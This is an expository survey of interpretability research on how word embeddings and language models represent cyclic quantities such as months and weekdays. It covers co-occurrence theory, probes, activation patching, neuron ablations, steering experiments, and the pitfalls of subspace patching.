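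The first component doesn't quite keep the years in order, even without noise. For σ = 1, it rises only from about 1911 to 1989 and falls slightly before and after that. So a rank correlation a little below 1 between this component and the year doesn't indicate a flaw in the sequence.

Karkada and colleagues list the curve for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku among the rippled curves they want to explain. Their explanation can only apply to this curve by analogy, because the number of characters since the last line break isn't a word in the text and so has no word co-occurrences.

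### Why a linear probe can still read the year

A linear probe can add waves together until they approximate a straight line. For a cycle with x between −1 and 1, the recipe is the Fourier series

x = (2/π) (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …).

The wave with n cycles accounts for 6/(π²n²) of the variance of x. One wave gives an R² of 0.61, the same limit as for a straight-line fit to a long cycle. Two waves give 0.76, five give 0.89 and ten give 0.94. In terms of the number of components r, Karkada and colleagues prove that the unexplained share is at most

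(6/π²) / (r/2 − 1/2)

when there are many values, so it falls roughly as 1/r. For places on a map, which have two coordinates, the bound falls only as 1/√r, and halving it takes about four times as many components. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes could read latitude and longitude from a modest number of principal components, which fits this picture, since the strongest components hold the slowest waves.

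To check the rate, Karkada and colleagues took Wikipedia embeddings for the years from 1900 to 2020, fitted probes on 60 random years and tested them on another 60. They repeated this 100 times for each number of components. The training error fell at about the predicted rate until there were as many components as training years. At that point it fell to zero and the test error rose sharply. A ridge penalty removed this peak in the test error.

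The proof assumes a cycle, but these years form an open sequence. That should make x easier for a linear probe to decode, because x doesn't have to jump from its highest value back to its lowest. With the open waves for σ = 1, the first component alone gives an R² of 0.95, and the first three give 0.99. The slower improvement in the real embeddings may come from noise or uneven coverage of different years.

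### Distance along the curve

If the years lie on a curve that bends through many dimensions, the straight-line distance between 1900 and 1990 says little about the ninety years between them. Modell and colleagues ask when distance measured along the curve recovers the real intervals. They scale every vector to length 1 and assume that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity between two vectors depends only on the distance d between the values:

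cosine similarity = g(d²),

where g is a smooth function that falls as d grows from zero. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For a short step, g(d²) is about 1 + g′(0)d², so the two vectors are about √(−2g′(0)) · d apart. Adding up many short steps gives their theorem:

length along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the concept's own units.

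One constant therefore converts the whole curve into years, however much it bends.

Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to isolate the features for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2's activations. They linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours, measured distances from 1900 through these links, and compared the resulting order with the calendar. Spearman's rank correlation was above 0.99, which is good evidence that the years lie in order along a curve. But a rank correlation compares only order, so it can't test whether distance along the curve grows by a constant amount each year.

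The exponential decline in Karkada and colleagues' theory violates the assumption about g. With exponential decline, the squared distance between two close values is proportional to d rather than d², as in the staircase described earlier, so the curve gets longer without limit as one adds values in between. This hardly matters for whole years, because every one-year step has the same length and counting steps still gives the right interval. Keeping only a few waves also makes the curve smooth again.

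### Tests on Wikipedia and in a language model

Karkada and colleagues counted word co-occurrences in 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles, using a vocabulary of 25,000 words and a window of 16 words on either side. They computed the embeddings directly from the eigenvectors of M instead of running word2vec. The co-occurrence table for the months of the year was close to circulant, except for the entries that pair a month with itself. Raising all of those entries by the same amount raises every eigenvalue equally, which leaves the order of the waves unchanged but makes the ring a smaller share of the variance.

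The embeddings matched the predicted shapes for months, all 365 dates and the years from 1700 to 2020. One free parameter, σ, came from the word counts and not from the embeddings, so the match isn't just a result of fitting the theory to the embeddings. The theory usually got the overall size of the waves wrong, because the real table also has many negative eigenvalues, but it seemed to get their relative sizes right.

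The results for months and years depart from the theory in places. The word "may" has another, more common meaning, which pulled May away from the other months, so the researchers left it out when computing the components. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which have so many articles that the word statistics for those years differ from those for other years.

In activations collected from Gemma-2-2B with prompts such as "The month of the year is January", the months again formed a ring and the years an open curve. When the prompt was only the month's name, May stayed out of place through all the layers. With the full sentence, May moved closer to the ring from layer to layer, so the model was using context that a word embedding doesn't have.

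The theory explains only part of how Gemma represents years. It doesn't predict that the activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble each other, which apparently happens because the model receives each digit as a separate token. For the US states, the researchers dropped Gemma's first component because it mostly separated names with two tokens, such as New York, from the rest. The next components varied slowly across the map, much as a model based on distance predicts.

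### Removing the months' own co-occurrences

If the ring came only from months appearing together, removing those co-occurrences should destroy it. To test this, Karkada and colleagues edited the table, setting Pᵢⱼ to PᵢPⱼ for every pair of months so that the whole block became zero. They describe this as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, but deleting sentences would also have changed some of the months' co-occurrences with other words, which the edit left intact.

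After the researchers erased the entries for pairs of months, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a ring in the right order. The inner products between the months came close to the erased entries.

Their explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near December than near August, and "beach" does the opposite. December and January therefore resemble each other through the company they keep, even if they never appear together. The time of year acts as a shared hidden variable t behind all these words. In the model, word i has its peak season at tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

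P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g (unrelated to Modell's) is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If two words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)),

where K(Δ) is the average over u of g(u) g(u + Δ). Co-occurrence now depends only on the interval between the two words' seasons. The circulant pattern that the theory had assumed for months follows for the whole seasonal vocabulary.

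The eigenvalues of the yearly waves grow in proportion to N, the number of seasonal words, while erasing the entries for pairs of months changes only 144 entries of the table. If g is a cosine and the N words are evenly spread over the year, the erased block is 12/N as strong as the main pattern, or 1.2% for a thousand words. Such a small change barely moves the main eigenvectors, and embeddings with few dimensions keep only these robust patterns. In the ideal case, embeddings with as many dimensions as words would reproduce every entry of the table, including the erased ones, and the months would no longer form a ring.

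The researchers also rebuilt the ring from very small tables. The circle reappeared in a table of the twelve months and ten seasonal helper words, even with the block for pairs of months still set to zero. The number words "one" to "seventeen" didn't restore the order. Adding more helper words reduced the error, and seasonal words reduced it faster than random ones.

The small tables are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers chose the seasonal words with a score that already used the calendar positions of the months. Words picked for following the calendar could be expected to restore its order. The test on the full vocabulary is more convincing because it did not select words this way.

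### Other symmetries, from chords to stars

A circle is the result of just one kind of regularity. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the theory to any group of symmetries, meaning a set of changes that can be combined and undone, such as rotations. If applying any of these changes to both words of a pair leaves the table the same, the group determines which patterns the embeddings can contain, and the text determines how strong each pattern is. For months, the changes are shifts by whole months and the patterns are the waves above.

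They first repeated the month analysis on a Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The average entry for each interval predicted the individual entries with an R² of 0.87. In the first circular plane, neighbouring months were a median of 31 degrees apart, compared with 30 in a perfect ring. In the second plane they were 66 degrees apart, rather than the predicted 60.

The second case was the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Here the changes are transposition, which moves every chord up by the same amount, and inversion, which swaps major and minor. Averaging over these changes left only 19 distinct values in the table, but the averaged table still accounted for 82% of the original's variance. None of 2,000 random relabelings of the chords accounted for nearly as much.

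The strongest pattern placed the major chords on one circle and the minor chords on another in the same plane, both ordered by music theory's circle of fifths. In the strongest wave, each semitone (the smallest step on a piano) moves a chord 150 degrees around its circle. A fifth is seven semitones, or 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns, so chords a fifth apart become neighbours. A circular probe fitted only for the longest period, twelve semitones, could therefore miss this pattern.

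The third case used activations for 188 stars and constellations, which Berdnikov and Liokumovich had collected from seven large language models. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the theory predicts a sphere with finer waves over its surface, just as it predicts finer waves around the ring of months. Storan and colleagues found these waves in the expected order in five of the seven models. In Mistral Large 2, the three-dimensional part of the leading components that best matched the true sky positions had an average cosine of 0.92 with them, compared with 0.12 for shuffled objects.

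The evidence linking these activations to text is weaker. Storan and colleagues had no access to the language model's training text, so they tested for symmetry in its activations instead. They found a fainter sphere in four astronomy guides, with a cosine of 0.55 against 0.22 for shuffled objects, but they had selected these four from 24 books because word co-occurrence in them tracked positions in the sky. Their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would give a sphere as clear as the model's. A model of that size could have been trained on that much, but this is a guess.

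### Rings in networks that do no calendar arithmetic

Word embeddings can't work out which month comes five months after November. They also form a ring, and so do the small networks in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. These are autoencoders that receive a list of which of 10,000 words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia, compress it to m numbers and try to recover the list. If fᵢ is 1 when word i is present and 0 otherwise, the reconstruction is

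max(0, ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ), with the sum over all other words j,

where wᵢ is the direction for word i. The sum is the interference from other words that share the same dimensions.

Researchers had usually treated interference as noise. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small networks tend to give correlated features perpendicular directions, and put them close together only when there isn't enough space. The newer experiments show why putting them close together can help. When "December" is present, "Christmas" probably is too, so interference from "December" pushes the reconstruction of "Christmas" toward the correct value. With m = 1,000, the directions for the months formed a ring, and seasonal words such as "summer" lined up with the matching months. The days of the week also formed a ring on a different corpus. A small transformer arranged the months in a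 circle even when it was trained only to list the words that had appeared so far.

The autoencoders formed a ring only when they had few dimensions relative to the number of features. Given twelve artificial features in a cyclic pattern, a network with fewer than six dimensions arranged them in a circle. One with six to ten dimensions put them in opposite pairs, and one with twelve gave each its own perpendicular direction. With Wikipedia text, the months also became perpendicular as m grew, at a value of m where the Roman numerals were still in order. Weight decay favours shared directions because they need smaller weights, so it kept related words together at larger values of m.

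This seems to contradict the result of Karkada and colleagues, in which the ideal ring remains even when the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are words. But the two kinds of model are trained to do different things. An autoencoder with enough dimensions does best by keeping every word separate, while a word embedding has to reproduce the co-occurrence table, in which the months are related. Large language models are trained to predict text, which may favor both keeping words separate and preserving their relationships, so neither result shows how their rings should change with size.

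These results make it unlikely that the ring of months is an artefact of probing. Word counts predict the ring, and it appears in principal components computed without labels from models trained on those counts. A probe on a particular network still needs the usual controls.

For the same reason, a circle of months is poor evidence that a model does calendar arithmetic. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* contrasts circles that come from word statistics with circles that a network learns for a task. In one experiment, a network learned to add numbers modulo 113 from data in which every pair of numbers appeared together equally often. Its embeddings still contained circles, and removing them cut its accuracy from 100% to 3%. The paper suggests distinguishing the two origins by checking whether the arrangement matches co-occurrence in the data. This check works for the artificial sums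 but not for months in a language model, where both origins would produce the same order around the circle.

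## Testing whether the model computes with the structure

Researchers test whether a model uses its ring of months for calendar arithmetic by changing the ring while the model runs and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. They also need to know how adding on a circle would differ from ordinary addition.

### Adding by rotation

Number the days from 0 for Monday. Day a then lies at the angle α = 2πa/7, and waiting b days is a turn through β = 2πb/7. The coordinates of the new position are

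cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

Friday is day 4, at 205.7 degrees, and three days are a turn of 154.3 degrees. They add up to 360 degrees, which is Monday's position, so passing from Sunday to Monday needs no extra step. The network can name the day by giving each candidate day c the score cos(α + β − 2πc/7), which is highest for the correct day. Every term in the two formulas multiplies a number from the day by a number from the duration. A linear map can't multiply its inputs together, so the network needs attention or an MLP for this step.

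In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found this method, nicknamed the "clock", in small transformers trained only on modular addition, which adds numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. Other researchers found a second circular method, the "pizza", in similar networks.

A language model could instead turn August into 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 into February. This differs from rotation in two testable ways. After ordinary addition, the activation still distinguishes 14 from 2, which are the same point on a ring of twelve months. Ordinary addition also requires an extra conversion when the result goes past December, and that step can go wrong.

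### Replacing the weekday plane

Engels and colleagues tested three models on the 49 weekday prompts described earlier and on 144 month prompts, which paired each of twelve months with each of twelve durations (for example, "Four months from January is").

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
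| Guessing | 7 of 49 | 12 of 144 |

GPT-2 has clear rings for weekdays and months but does no better than guessing at calendar arithmetic, so having a ring is not enough to do the task. Mistral's mistakes are weak evidence about its method. On months, 17 of its 19 wrong answers were one month too early, which could come from an angle slightly too small or a sum that was one too low. It also failed all seven prompts that asked for the day seven days later, although a full turn around the ring should leave the day unchanged.

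The intervention changed the activation at the day's token. It used the circular probe described earlier, with W for the top five principal components and P for the fitted map to the circle. If h̄ is the average activation over all prompts and t′ is the new day's point on the unit circle, the edited activation is

h* = h̄ + WᵀP⁺(t′ − PWh̄),

where P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P, which converts two circle coordinates back into five component values. Applying the probe to h* gives exactly t′. Everything outside the plane is average, so the model can't recover the original day from another part of that activation. The new point also comes from the calendar rather than from a run with the new day.

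For each prompt, they edited the activation to represent each of the other days or months, which made 294 weekday edits and 1,584 month edits. They then measured the model's score (logit) for the original correct answer minus its score for the new one. In the early layers, replacing only the plane had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a run with the new day. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components and leaving the rest of the activation alone. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token.

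A further test on layer 5 of Mistral placed the activation at 100 angles and at radii from 0 to 2, and recorded the model's top answer each time. The answer depended mainly on the angle. This is expected if the model computes by rotation, but also if it reads the day from the angle, looks up the day's number and adds.

The plane from the sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides a check on the probe. Engels and colleagues had fitted the probe to the same few prompts that they edited, whereas the SAE had learned its directions from over a billion tokens of general text. They fitted a circular probe inside the SAE's weekday plane for layer 8 of Mistral and repeated the edits. The average score difference was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the ordinary probe, where a negative value means that the new answer scored higher. When they used both layer 8 probes on layer 6, the SAE probe still reached −2.32,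 but the ordinary probe gave 0.03, meaning that the two answers scored about the same on average. The plane that represents the weekday in these prompts is therefore close to one that the model uses in ordinary text.

None of these edits tests whether the calendar order matters, because the rest of the network could also decode the day from a circle with the days in scrambled order. Refitting the probe to a scrambled order and repeating the edits would show how much of the effect depends on the calendar order.

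### A circle for the answer

Engels and colleagues also looked for a circle at the last token, where the model produces its answer, but the top principal components showed no obvious one. They then fitted a regression that gave each starting day and each duration its own vector, and subtracted the regression's predictions from the activations. At layer 25 of Mistral, the remainder formed a clear circle, with points ordered by the answer.

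This subtraction removes only what the starting day and the duration contribute separately. It can't remove the answer, because each answer occurs exactly once with every starting day and once with every duration. The result also shows that a search of the top components can miss a circle.

They suggested that the models might be using the clock or the pizza method in their late MLP layers. But a circle for the answer could also form after the model had found the answer by some other method, because a model about to write "Thursday" represents Thursday, and representations of weekdays tend to form rings whatever the task.

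### Ordinary sums in Llama-3.1-8B

Feucht and colleagues looked for where in Llama-3.1-8B the addition happens. They gave the model questions about months, weekdays and hours, with offsets of up to two full cycles, and plain sums of the form "a+b=".

The model's mistakes already suggest ordinary addition. For offsets of up to twelve months, it answered 82% of the prompts correctly. It made no mistakes on the 66 prompts that stay within the year, so it must have answered only about 67% of the other 78 correctly. A model that used rotation would do equally well on both groups. However, Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, answered 77 of the corresponding 78 prompts from Engels and colleagues correctly, so the difficulty depends on the model or the wording.

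To find where the model holds each quantity, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace to patch. The columns of a matrix R are perpendicular unit vectors, and the patch replaces the activation h with

h + RRᵀ(h′ − h),

where h′ comes from another prompt. Training adjusts R until the patch produces the desired answer. For example, a subspace for the starting month should carry October from "six months after October" into "two months after April", so that the model answers December. They trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts for each task and tested on 512 more, using subspaces of up to 16 dimensions. The table gives success rates at the last token in layer 18.

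| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, the success rate for the starting month dropped by about 80 points, so this layer seems to combine the two inputs. Circular probes found the ring at the month's own token but no reliable ring for the answer at this point, though they could have missed a faint one. Patching between different tasks provides stronger evidence.

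Researchers took the activation from "6+8=" and patched it into a question about months, using the months and addition subspaces together. If the model represents an ordinary sum at this point, it should convert the patched 14 into February, whatever the original question was. Such patches produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, the rate was comparable to the model's accuracy on unedited prompts.

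Patching the activation from "six months after August" into a plain addition problem made the model answer 14 (8 + 6) or 114. Across such patches, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. The extra hundred may appear because answering calendar questions never requires a hundreds digit, so the patch leaves it undetermined.

Prompts with the same answer month but different sums, such as 3 and 15, produced different numbers. A position on a ring of twelve months can't distinguish these sums, because both land on March. When the model got the month wrong, as with twenty months after October, the patch still revealed the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. Many of the model's errors must therefore occur when it converts the sum into a month.

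### The circles that do the adding

If layer 18 holds an ordinary sum, it may store it in the periodic form that other models use for numbers. Feucht and colleagues applied Fourier probes fitted on plain addition to the calendar prompts, and found circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 there too. They then tried to control the answer by moving the activation around these circles. For each period T and a target sum n′, they set the two probe outputs to

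αr cos(2πn′/T) and αr sin(2πn′/T),

where r is the original radius and α is now a scaling factor. They used periods 2, 5 and 10 for weekdays, added 20 and 50 for months and hours, and included 100 only for plain addition. Changing the sum for "four months after March" from 7 to 6, for instance, should change the answer from July to June.

With α = 10, the edits moved the answers to the intended targets on average, but this setting expands each circle to ten times its original radius, far from where the activations normally lie. Results also varied a lot between prompts. Steering mostly worked for "seven months after January" and largely failed for "three months after January". The result shows that these directions can influence calendar answers, but it is weaker evidence that the directions determine those answers when the circles are their normal size.

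The neurons provide better evidence. Each neuron in this MLP computes

SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

and adds that multiple of its output vector d to the residual stream. SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs. Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each d lay in the answer subspace for plain addition, and chose the 28 neurons that scored above 0.4. These are about 0.2% of the neurons in the layer. The corresponding sets for months and weekdays, with 16 and 15 neurons, lay entirely within the 28, and the set for hours had only one neuron outside it.

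They then switched off either these 28 neurons or all the others in the layer. The table gives accuracy for offsets within one cycle. (The unedited accuracies differ slightly from those reported elsewhere in the paper.)

| Task | Unedited | Only the 28 active | The 28 switched off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
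| Plain addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

Most of what this layer contributes to these tasks therefore comes from the 28 neurons. Switching them off also lowered accuracy on other wordings of the questions, for example from 95% to 50% on one weekday prompt. The cut-off of 0.4 was chosen by eye. With only the 28 neurons active, most of the errors came from sums of two large numbers, so some neurons with long periods are probably missing from the set.

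The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For a given prompt, the output vectors in one group add up to a vector whose angle encodes the sum modulo that period. With "four hours after 18:00" and a period of 10, the 18 is at 288 degrees and the 4 is at 144 degrees. These angles add up to 432 degrees, which is a full turn plus 72 degrees. That is the position of 2, the last digit of 22. The activations of two neurons depend on whether the sum is odd or even. Switching off only those two moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours.

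In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one of the two factors depends mainly on the starting value and the other mainly on the offset. These neurons can supply the products used in the formulas for adding angles, though this alone doesn't establish that they follow those formulas. Llama may therefore compute with circles based on the decimal system rather than the calendar.

Weekdays fit this account less well. When Feucht and colleagues patched weekday activations into plain addition, the sums came out four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. In the steering experiment, counting Saturday as 0 worked best, which would make Monday 2. They chose both numberings after seeing the results and say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. The patches still produced numbers in a consistent order, and the drop in accuracy without the 28 neurons doesn't depend on the numbering.

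### How the two results fit together

Engels and colleagues edited the day's representation at its own token in the early layers, while Feucht and colleagues studied the last token at layer 18, after the day's information had reached it. The first experiment shows that the plane encodes the day's identity and that later layers use it from there. The edits would have the same effect whether those layers rotate around the week or look up a number for the day and do ordinary addition.

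In the second experiment, Llama-3.1-8B's month activations at layer 18 still distinguish 3 from 15, so the model hasn't yet reduced the sum to a position in the year. The calendar ring can still supply the starting month and later represent the answer. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model converts 14 to February, leaving that for later work. They tested only addition, so the model might handle questions such as "four months before July" differently.

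The studies used different models, and Mistral could add in another way. Patching activations from calendar questions into plain addition would settle this. If Mistral rotates around the months, patches from questions with sums of 3 and 15 should have the same effect.

### When a patch creates its own effect

Both studies rely on replacing part of an activation, which can change the answer even when the model doesn't normally use that part. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network with three hidden units. Given an input x, the network sets (h₁, h₂, h₃) to (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always zero, but it would affect the output if it were not. The output therefore comes only from the third.

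Suppose the input is 3, and the researcher patches from a run with the input 8 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden units change from (3, 0, 3) to (5.5, 2.5, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 2.5 + 3 = 8. The patch seems to have replaced the input, but it left the third unit, which carries the input to the output, unchanged. It used the difference between the two runs in the first unit to activate the second. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between the units is artificial in this toy network, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges their roles. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

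They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The correct next word is "Mary". They used DAS to find one direction in the layer 8 MLP and one in the residual stream after that layer, each meant to encode the order of the names. The table lists how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

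| Part replaced | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Makelov and colleagues found that most of the effect in the MLP depended on a part of the direction that can't reach the output by itself, and that replacing the whole MLP activation did nothing useful. Neither was true of the residual stream. They could even find an effective direction after giving the MLP random weights. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to such misleading effects because everything at that token position passes through it, so the signal can't bypass the patch.

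The residual stream is not completely safe, though. In Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, the concern is that a learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations and w the direction in which the output increases fastest. To a first approximation, replacing everything changes the output by w·Δ, and replacing only the part along a unit vector d changes it by (w·d)(d·Δ). The best choice of d gives

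½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖),

which is always at least as large as w·Δ. It is positive even when replacing the whole activation has no effect. In the three-unit network above, the best direction would move the output 2.08 times as far as replacing all three units.

DAS tends to find such directions when its training objective keeps rewarding higher confidence in the desired answer, as the cross-entropy objective used by Feucht and colleagues does. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared one-dimensional DAS patches with whole-activation patches at 18,221 locations in six small language models. The DAS patches had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of those locations. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole-activation patch.

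They recommend reporting both effects. If replacing the whole activation at a location does nothing, they advise against treating a learned patch there as evidence about that location. This comparison wouldn't catch every illusion. In the three-unit network, patching the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole activation, so researchers also need to remove the disconnected part where they can identify it. Researchers also disagree about what to call these effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz discuss a reply to Makelov and colleagues in which Wu and colleagues argue that the effects can reveal real causal structure that the model doesn't normally use.

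The weekday plane holds up well against these objections. Engels and colleagues fitted their probe to the activations and did not train it to change the model's answer. They also limited it to the five directions of greatest variation, so it is unlikely to include a dormant direction. The effect was close to that of replacing the whole activation and did not clearly exceed it.

The DAS results need more support. Feucht and colleagues also replaced whole activations at the last token, which transferred the weekday offset 81% of the time at layer 15, and the answer from about layer 18. This couldn't isolate the starting day, because the activation there already contained the offset too. The high success rates for starting values just before the MLP therefore come only from interventions on learned subspaces. Replacing whole activations between prompts with the same offset would give a reference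 for the size of that effect.

The patches between tasks are much harder to explain as a product of training. Feucht and colleagues trained the months subspace to produce months from month prompts and the addition subspace to produce numbers from plain sums. Neither training run rewarded the model for answering 14 after a patch from "six months after August".

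## Testing whether the positions between values mean anything

Replacing one weekday with another in a model's activations does not test the positions between them. When Engels and colleagues moved Mistral's activations around the weekday circle, they recorded only the top answer, which is always one of the seven days. A position halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday could represent midnight, doubt about which day it is, or nothing.

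### What a fitted curve assumes

Researchers usually turn seven centroids into a ring by fitting a periodic cubic spline, a smooth closed curve made of cubic pieces. If u runs from 0 to 1 over the week, the curve σ(u) passes exactly through the centroid for day d at u = d/7. With evenly spaced centroids, the spline stays within about 0.2% of a perfect circle whether or not the model uses the arcs between the days, so the curve's shape isn't evidence that it does.

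The continuous manifold assumption requires that natural activations occur in the arcs between values, and that the network's behaviour matches the position when a researcher moves an activation there. Neither is enough alone, because activations can land in an arc for unrelated reasons, and a network produces some output wherever a researcher puts its activation.

### The case for a continuous week

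Engels and colleagues noticed that their plots had no points between neighbouring days. They therefore gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane of the unmodified weekdays. The early version of each day lay closer to the previous day and the late version closer to the next. This is the pattern we would expect if the model represented the week continuously, but they showed it only in a plot and did not compare it with phrases unrelated to time.

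In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on behaviour. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and similar questions about months, letters and ages. They took the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32, averaged it over all questions with the same answer, and fitted a spline through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities.

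They then moved the activation from one answer's centroid to another's in 50 steps, either along the fitted curve (manifold steering) or in a straight line (linear steering). Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability passed smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday, but along straight lines it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. In the weekday task, the total distance of the outputs from the curve of natural outputs was 0.34 for manifold steering and 0.93 for linear steering. The ratio of linear to manifold distance averaged 2.8 over the four tasks.

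They also worked backwards from the outputs. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. The resulting weekday paths bent towards the activation curve and matched it with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line.

These experiments show that the route matters when crossing the ring, but they are weak evidence that the arcs between neighbouring days mean anything. A curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday by construction, so the days would appear in order even if the arcs meant nothing. Between neighbouring days the two routes hardly differ, since the midpoint of a straight line from Tuesday to Wednesday is at 0.90 of the ring's radius. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because linear steering replaced the whole activation, while manifold steering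 replaced only 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation.

Smooth behaviour so close to the output is also easy to get. Suppose the model's scores for Tuesday and Wednesday change in proportion to the distance moved, with each day leading by L at its own centroid. If the other words are negligible, the probability of Wednesday after a fraction t of the way is

1 / (1 + exp(L(1 − 2t))).

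With L = 3, the output rises from 5% to 18%, 50%, 82% and 95% at equally spaced positions. It changes smoothly even though the model in this example has only two states and represents nothing between them.

### Seven steps around the ring

Gupta and colleagues steered much earlier, at layer 2, so that most of the network still had to process the edited activation. In the sentence templates described at the start, such as the one about a missed train, they edited the activation at the weekday and measured the effect at the full stop. Weekdays have only about 2% of the next-token probability there, compared with 74% in the arithmetic questions, so the task doesn't force the model to choose a day. If a is the original activation and c is the centroid for the day in the sentence, the edited activation is

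x = a + σ(u) − c.

As the researchers moved x around the ring at constant speed, the outputs changed in steps, hardly at all near each weekday and quickly in the arcs between weekdays. When they steered at layer 28 instead, the outputs changed much more smoothly. The contrast between the days and the arcs grew from layer to layer, so it came from the network's processing and not only from the final choice of a word.

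They then measured local sensitivity, which is how much the layer 28 activation changes after a small nudge at layer 2. Earlier work had found that natural activations often lie on activation plateaus, regions where small nudges have little effect. Over the plane of the ring, sensitivity had seven minima, one at each weekday. The minima extended inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel, which gave the paper its title. The table gives the sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days.

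| Direction of the nudge | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, outside the centroids' space | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The large differences are along the ring, where the network has to switch from one day to the next at some point. A plateau should be flat in every direction. By that standard, the pattern is modest in Llama and absent in GPT-2 XL, so the steps are better evidence for seven states than the spokes are.

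The steps could also come from the model's vocabulary, which has seven weekday names and no words for positions between them. Gupta and colleagues removed the weekday names from the output distribution and measured the change again. The effect was smaller but still had seven peaks. Randomly chosen tokens also showed the pattern, and the tokens that followed it most closely were no more similar to the weekday names than random tokens were.

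A continuous representation of the week would be hard to find at layer 2, because the activation at "Tuesday" has passed through very little of the network and must still consist largely of that token's vector. The seven days therefore give little more than seven separate points on the circle. The steps show that the network treats a position between two days much like the nearer day, but they don't rule out a continuous representation that the model builds in later layers.

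Gupta and colleagues saw the same stepwise changes when they edited the weekday token at layer 2 in the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used, while edits at the answer position in layer 28 again gave smooth changes. This comparison changes the token as well as the layer, because steering at the answer position did not succeed before layer 18.

### Clock time lies off the ring

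A position between two days is of little use for processing a sentence about a missed train, so a question about the hour is a fairer test. If the ring represented time continuously, each day would span about 51 degrees, and times near midnight would lie about 26 degrees from noon.

Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences that named one of 22 clock hours and then a day, and recorded the activation at the day's name. Early times shifted the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had seen. But the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Weather phrases, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

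The model represents clock time clearly, but in a different direction from the weekday ring. The first principal component varied with the hour, and the second and third contained the ring. The ring's plane accounted for only 0.2% of the variance between the averages for different hours.

They also tested whether the small shifts affect the model's predictions. They used 84 prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour that the model predicted, treating forms such as "7pm" and "19:00" as the same hour. If the model represented time as a continuous clock, moving halfway to the next day should change the predicted time by twelve hours. The change was less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute, at every layer from 2 to 28.

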